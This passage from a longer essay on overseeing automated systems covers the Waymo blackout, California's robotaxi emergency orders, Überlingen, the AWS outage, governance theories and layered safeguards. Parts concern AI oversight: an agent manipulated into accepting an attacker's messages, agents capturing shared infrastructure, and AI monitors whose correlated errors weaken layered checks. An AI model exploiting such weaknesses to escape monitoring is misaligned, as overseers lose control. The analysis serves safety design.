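The city also struggled to reach anyone who could help. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the hotline. The same surge that left cars stuck therefore slowed the channel for reporting them. Dispatchers had also had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they called five times without an effective response and the mayor had to text the company.

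Mayor Daniel Lurie did the same in December. At 5:46 p.m. he told Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine. According to the texts in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), he seems to have learned only at 8:24 p.m. that the company had suspended its service. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Refusing new passengers does not move a car that is already stuck in a junction, and a backlog takes time to clear.

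The SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks this is an undercount because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports, but admits that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four. Both filings come from parties to a dispute about regulation, not from a regulator, but they broadly agree on what happened. Waymo's representative conceded a "small number of instances" of cars obstructing first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

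Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should shorten detection. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out. That one decision settles many requests, so cars there need to send fewer. The evidence that these fixes work comes from Waymo itself, and the next large outage will be a better test.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. San Francisco asked California to make companies write emergency plans that fit the size of their fleets and test those plans in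 exercises with local agencies.

### Emergency orders to robotaxi fleets

The emergency provisions of California's new robotaxi rules took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. Companies must respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can send an electronic order to clear driverless cars from an area, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

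Reports differ on the deadline for these orders. According to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave the area. According to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, they have two minutes to clear the cars from the zone. The difference matters because a company can send an instruction to every car within seconds, but a car in gridlock may be stuck for half an hour.

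The rules address some of what went wrong in the blackout. At 5:32 and 5:37 p.m., the city sent messages asking robotaxi companies to avoid the area of the burning building, but a Waymo still blocked one of the fire crews. Such a message can now be a binding order. An answer in 30 seconds would also have been much better than one in 53 minutes.

But a quick answer helps only if the person who answers can get the car moved. A car waiting for an overloaded remote assistant may be unable to obey an order to leave, and a police officer's hand signals may contradict the order. The rules therefore also require companies to give first responders access to a manual override. A firefighter can then move the car, but has to leave the fire to do it. At the March hearing, the city and Waymo agreed that first responders were moving too many disabled cars.

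CDLLife reports that the same rules let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet. In principle, the DMV could use this power to stop a fleet from growing too large for its support staff, but it would first need to know how many requests the staff can handle at peak times.

### Stop, slow, restrict, roll back or hand over

Stopping a system requires the least understanding of the problem, so it is the natural choice when time is short. It works well if the stopped system is harmless. A trading router that has stopped sending orders can't lose more money on new trades, though the firm still owns the shares it has already bought. But an aircraft has to land before it can stop, and an AI agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave some of them in two places and others in neither. Designers should therefore decide in advance what a safe stop looks like. For a robotaxi,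 this usually means a parking space or the side of the road, and Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park.

Slowing a system down increases *H* instead of reducing the other three terms. If Knight's router had been limited to sending orders at a tenth of the speed, 45 minutes of confusion might have cost roughly a tenth as much. A speed limit can also apply all the time, so nobody has to detect the problem first. But it slows down legitimate work too, and it can create new hazards, as a slow car does on a freeway.

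A restriction stops the dangerous part of a system's work and lets the rest continue, as the DMV's freeway order of November 2026 did. The order came six days after Waymo's cars entered the construction zone near Burlingame, which is fast for a public authority but too late to protect the workers there. A regulator's restriction can only prevent later incidents, so the car and the company have to deal with the one under way. Somebody also has to check whether a restriction was enough. CBS News reports that the DMV acted after an earlier restriction and Waymo's own corrections had failed to prevent a repeat.

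Rolling back to an earlier version of the software is often sensible when a fault appears just after an update, but the earlier version has to work in present conditions. At Knight it didn't, because incoming orders now carried a flag that the old code interpreted differently. A company can check that an earlier version still works by practising the rollback in advance.

Handing over to a person brings in judgment that the software lacks, as when a remote assistant tells a car that it may cross a dark junction. Handing over takes longer than the other options if the person first has to work out what is happening. It also fails if all the systems need the same person at once, or if the person isn't paying attention, as in Tempe. A system that relies on handing over therefore needs something safe to do while it waits.

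None of these actions reverses what has already happened. Knight could not simply cancel 4 million trades. The exchanges cancelled some trades after the Flash Crash, but a trader could not count on that. A company can ask for a mistaken payment back, and can restore deleted files if it has a backup, but it cannot make people forget confidential information or undo a 40-minute ambulance delay.

For an action that cannot be undone, *H* may end at the moment of execution, so any check has to come earlier. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes to give its user time to intervene, but this slows correspondence. Companies can also have their reviewers check only irreversible actions. If these make up 60 of the 1,500 hourly requests and software can safely handle the rest, the 20 reviewers have 20 minutes for each one instead of 48 seconds. Sorting the requests correctly is the difficult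 part, since the software may classify a payment as routine when nobody can recover it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of the human tendency to trust a machine too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

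These duties have been postponed. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for education or recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the Act's approach to oversight suits systems designed to work largely without people.

The article covers much of the control loop, and its reference to a safe state allows for the possibility that stopping a system could cause harm. But it sets no response time and no minimum number of reviewers. A provider could supply a good stop button to an employer that has one person watching a thousand decisions an hour. Such oversight is arguably not "effective", and Telukunta and colleagues would call it ceremonial, but a court or regulator would have to decide what counts as effective.

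The provider and the employer would also have to agree on what a safe state is. If the employer stops an agent that screens job applications, the unfinished applications probably have to go to a person, and the deadline has to move if there are more than that person can read in time.

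## Coordinating many controllers

A provider and an employer who share one AI agent only have to agree with each other. A city street or a stretch of airspace has many controllers, and they can fail together even when each does its own job well.

### Gaps, overlaps and conflicting goals

A gap is a part of the process that nobody controls, often because each controller believes another is controlling it. If two parents each assume the other will collect their child from school, neither does. An overlap is a part that several controllers act on at once, as when a learner and an instructor both use the pedals in a dual-control car. Leveson considers accidents most likely in these places, where controllers share a process or control neighbouring ones.

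Controllers can also have incompatible goals even when it is clear who does what. Chin and colleagues distinguish vertical alignment, in which a part's goals fit those of the system it serves, from horizontal alignment, in which they fit the goals of the other parts. An organisation can have vertical alignment without horizontal alignment. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company's team of agents that share a daily pool of credits for an online service. Each agent uses credits whenever this helps with its task, as the company wants. The pool runs out well before the end of the day, and every agent stops, including those that used little.

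Language models do this in experiments too. Reid and colleagues describe simulations in which Piatti and colleagues gave groups of models a shared fishery or pasture and neutral instructions. In most rounds the models soon exhausted the resource, although they could have chosen a sustainable strategy.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Shortly before midnight on 1 July 2002, two aircraft collided near Überlingen, a German town on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. One was a Russian Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and the other was a Boeing 757 carrying cargo to Brussels. Both had been cruising at 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator.

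Two controllers were supposed to keep the aircraft apart. One was the air traffic control centre in Zurich, which was responsible for both flights. The other was TCAS, a collision warning system on board each aircraft. When two aircraft get dangerously close, their TCAS units coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other to descend. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, radar-based air traffic control made mid-air collisions rarer from the 1950s onwards but did not eliminate them, so engineers developed TCAS in the 1980s to reduce the remaining risk.

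In Zurich, one air traffic controller was working alone while his colleague rested, a night-time practice that management had tolerated for years. He was covering two desks with radar screens set to different scales, and a delayed Airbus needed his help to land at Friedrichshafen. Technicians working on the centre's equipment had, without his knowledge, switched off the visual warning of converging aircraft. They had also asked to disconnect the main telephone system. He refused at first because he needed it, but agreed a few minutes later. The backup line was faulty, and he tried seven times to reach Friedrichshafen on it.

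At the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe, a warning about the two aircraft appeared 128 seconds before the collision. The radar controller there tried to phone Zurich but could not get through. The regulations did not allow him to warn the crews himself on the emergency frequency, and the BFU thinks doing so would have caused confusion. Karlsruhe had no authority over the aircraft, and Zurich, which did, had not seen the danger. Zurich's main telephone system was working again 55 seconds before the collision, but nobody had told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer Karlsruhe's next three calls.

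The air traffic controller and TCAS then gave the Tupolev conflicting instructions. The controller noticed the danger 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb, and the pilot in command replied that air traffic control was guiding them down. The controller in Zurich repeated the instruction to descend, and both aircraft descended and collided.

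Both instructions had reasonable grounds. TCAS picked the Boeing to descend because it was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev. The Tupolev was the natural choice for Zurich because its flight data already showed it going down to 35,000 feet later in its route. The BFU concludes that the air traffic controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. TCAS would presumably have prevented it too if both crews had obeyed. But if two controllers each choose which of two aircraft to send down, on unrelated grounds and without consulting each other, they will choose different aircraft about half the time.

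The controllers had no reliable way to learn each other's instructions. TCAS did not automatically transmit its advice to the ground, so Zurich depended on the crews to report it by radio. The Boeing's crew did so 13 seconds before the collision, when the air traffic controller had turned back to the Airbus. TCAS can reverse its instructions if a crew does the opposite of what it advises, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending together and never met that condition.

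The crews also lacked a consistent rule about which controller had priority. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets the worldwide rules, warned pilots against manoeuvring contrary to TCAS, but in an annex of mainly technical specifications. Another ICAO document left the choice to the pilots' "best judgement". The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's flight manual treated air traffic control as more important. The Boeing's operator had based its training on an American circular that clearly instructed pilots to follow TCAS. Each crew therefore did roughly what its own company's documents suggested.

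In October 2002, the BFU recommended that pilots follow TCAS even when air traffic control contradicts it. It later asked ICAO to develop an automatic link to show controllers the TCAS advice. Skyguide, the company that ran the Zurich centre, accepted the criticism of its training and safety management, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

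A priority rule still depends on people following it under pressure. In June 2011, two aircraft near Bern came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. One crew had begun following TCAS but then switched to air traffic control's instructions, according to Swiss findings that Squawk7777 (2013) reposted on a pilots' forum.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Coordination can also fail inside a single company, between programs it wrote itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other businesses. On the night of 19 October 2025, its systems in Northern Virginia began to fail, and the disruption lasted more than 14 hours. Among other things, it put the messaging service Signal out of action for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*.

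AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the disruption to the programs that maintain the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. One program, the DNS Planner, regularly writes a new plan for which addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently so that updates continue if one fails.

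Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. Suppose plan 99 is in force when Enactor A picks up plan 100. A's check succeeds, but A is then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, the Planner writes ten more plans, and Enactor B quickly applies plan 110 everywhere. When A reaches the database's main address, it overwrites plan 110 with plan 100, because it made its check before plan 110 was in force. B has finished and is deleting plans much older than its own, so it deletes plan 100, which is now in use.

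The plan numbers are invented, but the sequence is the one AWS describes. It left the main address record empty and prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the record by hand.

Every program worked as designed. Two purchasing agents make the same error when both read a shared balance before either has spent anything. Each Enactor needed to check the plan's age in the same step as writing the address, and the clean-up needed to leave the active plan alone.

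Engineers found the source within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but by then other controllers were having problems. One program must regularly renew its contact with every physical server before it can start new virtual computers there. When the database came back, this program tried to renew so many contacts that attempts expired before they were complete and went back into the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queue by limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the program.

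Later that morning, an automatic health check began removing working machines from service. New machines were going into use before their network settings had arrived, so they alternately failed and passed the check. The extra checking overloaded the health system and set off automatic transfers that took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., the engineers switched off these transfers, and the machines came back. Taking machines out of service makes sense when a few are broken, but here it made things worse because the machines worked and their network settings were only late.

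This is the company's own account. It describes the software in enough detail to be credible but gives less detail about how the organisation responded. The Pragmatic Engineer's *How AWS deals with a major outage* notes that the account does not explain why the repair took so long.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide on its own authority until it could correct the fault. After Überlingen, by contrast, a rule change had to go through ICAO, national authorities, manufacturers and airlines.

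### Three tiers and four practices

Reid and colleagues sort systems of AI agents by this difference in authority. They define three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common: a single owner, shared rules, or nothing.

They then examine four practices. Attribution means establishing which agents, and which people or organisations behind them, caused an outcome. Authorisation means making sure each agent acts with a mandate from whoever it works for. Oversight means keeping the agents' activity visible to people who can interpret it and intervene. Evaluation means finding out, before and during use, whether the system is fit for its purpose.

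The table shows what remains of each practice as common authority weakens. Its last column combines the precautions that Reid and colleagues recommend for open environments with the consequences of having no common authority.

| | One organisation governs all agents | Several organisations share rules | Nobody governs the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Give every agent instance its own identity and a named owner, and reconstruct events from the logs | Join the participants' signed logs through a shared identity system | Log one's own agents; outsiders may be untraceable unless they use a voluntary identity scheme |
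| Authorisation | Narrow permissions at each handover and check them again before each sensitive action | Also have both sides confirm the terms, and allow time to cancel | Limit what one's own agents can do and treat outside requests as untrusted |
| Oversight | Monitor, pause or stop any agent | Monitor one's own agents, while a shared monitor looks for patterns across all of them | Monitor and stop one's own agents only |
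| Evaluation | Test the complete system with deliberate faults | Test jointly, or simulate the other participants' agents | Have testers play hostile outsiders |
| Who can act | The organisation | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform or the joint agreement for everything shared | Each organisation for its own agents; anything more needs voluntary cooperation |

Reid and colleagues illustrate the move from the first tier to the second with a purchase of server hardware. A company lets its agent spend up to $20,000, realises during several days of negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. The Enactor made the same mistake of relying on a check that had gone out of date. Within one company, a manager could cancel the transfer, but here the supplier may already have shipped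 the goods, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A second check just before signing would have prevented the problem.

Shared rules also have to mean the same thing to everyone. Two companies' agents may exchange a form with a field called "deadline", which one company understands as the day the goods leave and the other as the day they arrive. The goods then arrive late even though each agent filled in the form correctly.

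Reid and colleagues illustrate how well a shared framework can work with a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because ICAO's rules connect two national systems. The example is fair, but the Überlingen collision also happened under ICAO's rules. A framework that leaves unclear which of two controllers takes priority may be more dangerous than having only one controller, because each party believes the question has been settled.

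Better coordination between agents is not always desirable either. Reid and colleagues cite research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no way to communicate with each other. If such algorithms learn not to undercut one another, their owners profit and drivers pay more, so the owners have little reason to look for the problem. A marketplace or regulator therefore has to watch prices across all the sellers.

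An organisation can also leave its tier without deciding to. The security company Zenity Labs manipulated an agent into adding a new chat connection and accepting an attacker's messages through it. The agent's owner would have kept governing it as if it could talk only to approved parties.

The framework is more useful for sorting controls than for predicting how well they work. Reid and colleagues selected risks and controls with the strongest evidence they could find, but much of that evidence comes from simulations and security demonstrations. Several of their second-tier examples also have people on one side. Walmart's agents, for instance, negotiate with human negotiators for its suppliers.

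### Perrow's dilemma

A single organisation can still choose whether to give authority to the centre or to the people closest to the work. The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies need central and local authority at the same time but cannot have both.

Perrow sorted systems by how tightly coupled they are and how complex their interactions are. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, the steps have a fixed order and there is little slack. People have no time to deliberate, so a central authority must work out the responses in advance and everyone must follow them. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators may not be able to see. The people on the spot therefore need the discretion to investigate and improvise.

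A railway is tightly coupled but fairly predictable, so central control suits it. A university is full of unexpected interactions but loosely coupled, so its departments can mostly run themselves. A nuclear power station has both tight coupling and complex interactions, so its operators must follow procedures immediately but also depart from them when they don't fit the situation. Perrow concluded that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable, however rare, and that society should abandon some of them, including nuclear power.

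The AWS outage had both properties. The failure of one address record spread to other services at once, and engineers had to improvise restarts that no recovery procedure covered.

### High-reliability organisations

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, responded to Perrow by studying organisations that seemed to do what he thought impossible. From the 1980s, they observed American air traffic control centres, the Diablo Canyon nuclear power station and US Navy aircraft carriers. They called these high-reliability organisations.

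On the carriers, they found that authority changed with the situation. Rank determined who gave orders during routine work. When flight operations became intense, decisions moved to whoever had the relevant skill, and senior officers might defer to junior specialists. Even the most junior person on deck could stop a landing without asking anyone if they saw something dangerous.

The psychologist Karl Weick explained in 1987 how this could answer Perrow. An organisation can use long training and shared stories to centralise the assumptions people reason from, and leave decisions to individuals. People who have learned the same priorities will make compatible choices without waiting for an order.

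The detailed fieldwork shows that authority can shift within one organisation, which answers the claim that it can't. But the researchers chose organisations with good records and did not compare them with similar ones that had bad records. Less successful carriers may have had the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of dangerous near misses behind an apparently excellent record, and thought that Perrow's theory explained them better.

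Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and colleagues criticised both sides in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). They argue that Perrow was too pessimistic because he thought of safety mainly in terms of redundant parts. Redundancy does add complexity, but designers can also make a system simpler or more loosely coupled. His sorting of whole industries hides these choices, since two plants in the same industry can have very different designs.

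Leveson and her colleagues argue that the organisations the Berkeley group studied did not really face Perrow's dilemma. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft miles apart. An aircraft carrier on a peacetime exercise can stop flying when conditions look dangerous, whereas a company usually has customers waiting. Leveson also objects that reliable individuals can make sensible local decisions that together cause an accident, as happened on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

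This last criticism seems the strongest, and Überlingen supports it. The collision also suggests that a system's degree of coupling can change. Zurich required a separation of seven nautical miles that night, and while the aircraft were farther apart than that, an air traffic controller had time to use his judgement. By the end of his first instruction to the Tupolev, they were closer than that and about 36 seconds from colliding. A rule that gives TCAS priority at that point leaves decisions to people while there is time and requires a fixed response when there isn't. An organisation running AI agents could do the same by letting teams handle unusual cases themselves but deciding in advance which program takes priority when two issue conflicting commands.

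This only partly resolves the dilemma. When something unforeseen happens and nobody has time to think, the fixed response may be wrong, and then Perrow is right that neither arrangement is good enough.

### Beer's Viable System Model

The British cyberneticist Stafford Beer proposed a more general division of authority in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and later books. His Viable System Model lists the functions an organisation needs to survive in a changing environment. An air traffic control centre can serve as an example.

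System 1 consists of the units that do the work, each with enough freedom to deal with its own surroundings. In the control centre, these are the teams that handle different parts of the airspace.

System 2 stops the units from disrupting one another. It works through timetables, common standards and handover procedures rather than orders from a superior. A rule about whether crews should follow TCAS or air traffic control would be part of System 2.

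System 3 manages the current operations of all the units together. It distributes staff and money and holds the units to account. It would decide whether one person may cover the night shift while technicians are taking equipment out of service. Beer added an audit channel, System 3*, that inspects the work directly, because the units' own reports may leave things out.

System 4 deals with the organisation's environment and its future, such as how the centre's job would change once aircraft carry their own collision warning system.

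System 5 sets the organisation's purpose and settles disputes between Systems 3 and 4, which arise because money spent preparing for the future is not available for today's operation.

Beer also wanted an alarm that goes straight to top management when a unit is in serious trouble. The pattern repeats at every scale, so a team within the centre has its own five functions, and so does the national company that owns the centre.

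The model builds on Ashby's law. No head office has enough different responses for everything that happens in its units, so the units have to absorb most disturbances themselves. If they resolve 95% of 1,000 daily problems, management handles only 50.

The best-known trial of Beer's model was Project Cybersyn in Chile. Beer worked with Salvador Allende's government from 1971 to connect nationalised factories to a control centre in Santiago, as the historian Eden Medina recounts in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, officials used the project's telex network to find shortages and direct the remaining trucks. The network clearly helped, but it might have helped just as much without Beer's model. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before anyone could test the complete design.

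Most of the other evidence comes from case studies, often written by consultants who applied the model themselves. These studies show that managers find the model useful for spotting missing functions, but they rarely compare the results with those of a similar organisation that used another method.

The model is also more useful for finding a missing function than one that works badly. The Zurich centre had quality assurance, which corresponds roughly to System 3*, but the BFU found that quality assurance staff knew about the single-person night shifts and tolerated them. A diagram of the organisation would have shown the audit function in its proper place without revealing this failure.

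Someone also has to perform the functions of System 3 and System 5. One company with many agents can assign these functions, but two robotaxi companies, a bus operator and a fire department have no common management to divide resources among them or decide what the street is for.

### Polycentric governance

In polycentric governance, several independent decision centres operate in the same domain, and none commands the rest. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren used the idea in 1961 to describe American metropolitan areas, where reformers wanted to merge dozens of overlapping local governments. The three argued that overlapping authorities can work well if they cooperate, compete and have ways to settle their conflicts.

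Around 1970, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this on policing by comparing three small suburbs that had their own police with three similar neighbourhoods served by the much larger Indianapolis force. Residents of the suburbs generally reported better service. Later studies found that larger organisations had an advantage in specialised work such as crime laboratories. So the best scale depends on the task, which is a good argument for having authorities of several sizes. It is also consistent with leaving vehicle safety to the state of California and letting its cities decide where robotaxis may wait.

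Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation water for generations without ruining them. These communities tended to have clear boundaries, rules suited to local conditions, monitors who answered to the users, cheap ways to resolve disputes, and penalties that started small. Users could help change the rules, and larger systems had nested levels of organisation. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies in 2010 and found broad support for these principles.

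This is much better evidence than the Viable System Model has, but it comes mainly from fairly stable communities whose members know one another and expect to meet again. Small penalties and a good reputation work only if identities last. An AI agent may exist for ten minutes, and an owner who has cheated can return with a new agent under a new name.

Companies have begun to build some of what agents would need. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026, according to Reid and colleagues. It lets a shop and the banks on both sides of a payment recognise when an agent has made a purchase for the cardholder. Project NANDA at MIT is building a registry that would record agents' accuracy and past incidents across many operators.

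These shared services can become targets. If agents report on one another's conduct, a group of them can praise its own members and complain about its competitors, and no operator is responsible for the accuracy of the resulting score. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship in one widely used kind of tool rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. They say that large-scale capture of this infrastructure by the agents that depend on it has not yet happened.

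Polycentric arrangements have two more general weaknesses. Some harms fall on people who belong to none of the decision centres, such as the drivers who paid more for petrol. Independent centres also need time to reach agreement. Aviation authorities can spend several years negotiating a priority rule for TCAS, but no such negotiation is possible in the 36 seconds before a collision.

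## Layering safeguards that can fail together

Engineers added TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system, because air traffic control occasionally lets two aircraft get too close. This is an example of defence in depth, which means protecting against the same harm with several barriers so that people stay safe if one fails. Wahlström and Rollenhagen describe these barriers as "multiple and independent", and it is harder to make barriers independent than to add more of them.

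### The Swiss cheese model

The British psychologist James Reason compared barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, which represent the barrier's weaknesses and keep changing in size and position. If a hazard gets through one slice, the next usually stops it, but an accident happens when holes in all the slices line up.

Reason distinguished active failures, the unsafe acts that directly lead to an accident, from latent failures, which can lie dormant for years. At Knight Capital, the active failure was the technician not updating the eighth server, and the unused Power Peg code was a latent failure.

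A set of layers prevents an accident if any one of them works. A control loop needs all of its capabilities to work, which is why four that were each 90% reliable gave a loop that was only about 66% reliable. But each layer is usually a control loop itself, so an alarm that nobody can act on does not count as a layer. Uber's test car in Tempe had two layers, the software and the operator, and neither had a complete loop.

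The Swiss cheese model pictures safeguards as slices and their weaknesses as holes, but it does not explain why the holes line up. They rarely do if they move at random. Adding safeguards helps much less when a common cause gives all of them the same weakness.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

Suppose a company has two safeguards against improper orders by its purchasing agent, and each misses 10% of them. If the safeguards fail independently, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of improper orders. A third such safeguard would reduce this to 0.1%.

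Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and a fifth of each one's failures come from a shared cause, such as an error in a supplier database that both consult. The shared cause defeats both safeguards 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the time. Each also fails separately 8% of the time, and these separate failures coincide 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of the time. Both safeguards therefore fail together about 2.6% of the time. Adding a third safeguard with the same shared cause lowers this only to about 2.1%, and adding more of them can't lower it below 2%.

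Reliability engineers use the beta-factor model to estimate how often layered safeguards fail together. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *q*, and a share *β* of those failures has a common cause that disables every layer, then all the layers fail together with a probability of about *βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ. When *q* is 10%, halving *β* from 20% to 10% gives two layers a joint failure rate of about 1.8%, which is lower than the 2.1% from adding a third layer and leaving *β* at 20%.

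The model assumes all the layers are equally reliable and their other failures are independent. It also assumes the common cause disables every layer in the group, as PTC's software manual *Common Cause Failure Models* explains. In practice, a cause may disable only two of three layers. The alpha-factor model allows for this by assigning a probability to each possible number of simultaneous failures, but it needs more data.

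Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much layered safeguards depend on failing independently. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time will all fail at once in one of 10 billion cases if their failures are independent, but in one of ten if they always fail together.

Several of the accidents already described involved common-cause failures. In Zurich, one night's maintenance work disabled both the visual warning of converging aircraft and the main telephone system. In the San Francisco blackout, one surge of requests delayed both the remote assistants and the hotline.

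### Four layers for a market of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, apply defence in depth to AI agents. They work at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and are concerned about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They think AGI may first emerge from many specialised agents that delegate work to one another, in which case no single developer would be able to test it before release. They propose four layers of protection:

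- **Market design** sets the rules under which agents trade. Agents work in an enclosed environment with monitored connections to the outside. Each has an identity tied to a legal owner, and may have to deposit a bond that it loses if it behaves maliciously or negligently. Circuit breakers slow or halt trading when activity rises suspiciously.
- **Baseline agent safety** sets minimum standards for each agent. For example, it must resist manipulation, and authorised overseers must be able to stop it.
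- **Monitoring and oversight** looks for harmful group behaviour that the rules did not anticipate. It relies on software, independent human overseers and testers who attack the market to find weaknesses.
- **Regulation** adds legal liability, insurance, common standards and limits on how much power one group of agents may accumulate.

Tomašev and colleagues expect these layers to be robust enough if their failures are "largely uncorrelated". They do not test this condition, and their design gives some reason to doubt it. The monitoring layer uses data that the market layer records. Reputation scores, access rights and legal liability all depend on one directory of identities. If someone corrupts that directory, a banned agent can return under a new name, and a court may not be able to find its owner. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that whoever captures such central infrastructure could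 disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons.

Many of the safeguards use AI models, which may judge whether an agent has fulfilled its contract, filter out malicious messages, and monitor other models for signs of trouble. Combining these safeguards helps less if the models make the same mistakes.

### Errors that AI models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that AI models share many errors. They examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. The researchers also found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrated models weaker than itself, because it accepted wrong answers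 that it would also have given.

In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) studied something closer to a safeguard. They had 28 models approve or reject factual claims, solutions to maths problems, computer programs and answers to questions. Asking the same model again usually produced nearly the same judgements. Among openly available models from different families, errors on items the models should have rejected had an average correlation of about 0.6. The correlation is between underlying scores that the researchers inferred from the yes-or-no votes.

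If two AI reviewers each miss 10% of improper orders and their scores have this correlation, about 3.9% of improper orders get past both under the same kind of statistical model. That is almost four times the 1% that would get past two independent reviewers, and it corresponds to a *β* of about 35%.

Adding more models to a majority vote does not eliminate error when the models tend to fail together. Li and Hai show that with an unlimited number of equally accurate models, the remaining error is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*ρ*). Here *p* is each model's accuracy, *ρ* is the correlation between models, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. With an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.6, the error falls from 20% for one model to about 14% for an unlimited number.

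The results for computer code are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority voting among three or five programs achieved less than half the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and about a quarter when the same model wrote all the programs. Failures overlapped even more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. This matters for safeguards because people need them most in unusual situations.

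Humans share errors too. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-launch program. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They ran 48 programs on a million inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake.

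Ron and colleagues nevertheless consider voting useful, because it cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Voting mainly protected against one program that had failed 10,469 times. Removing that program would have lowered the single-program average to about 173 without any voting, but voting is still valuable if nobody knows in advance which program is bad. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, because voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

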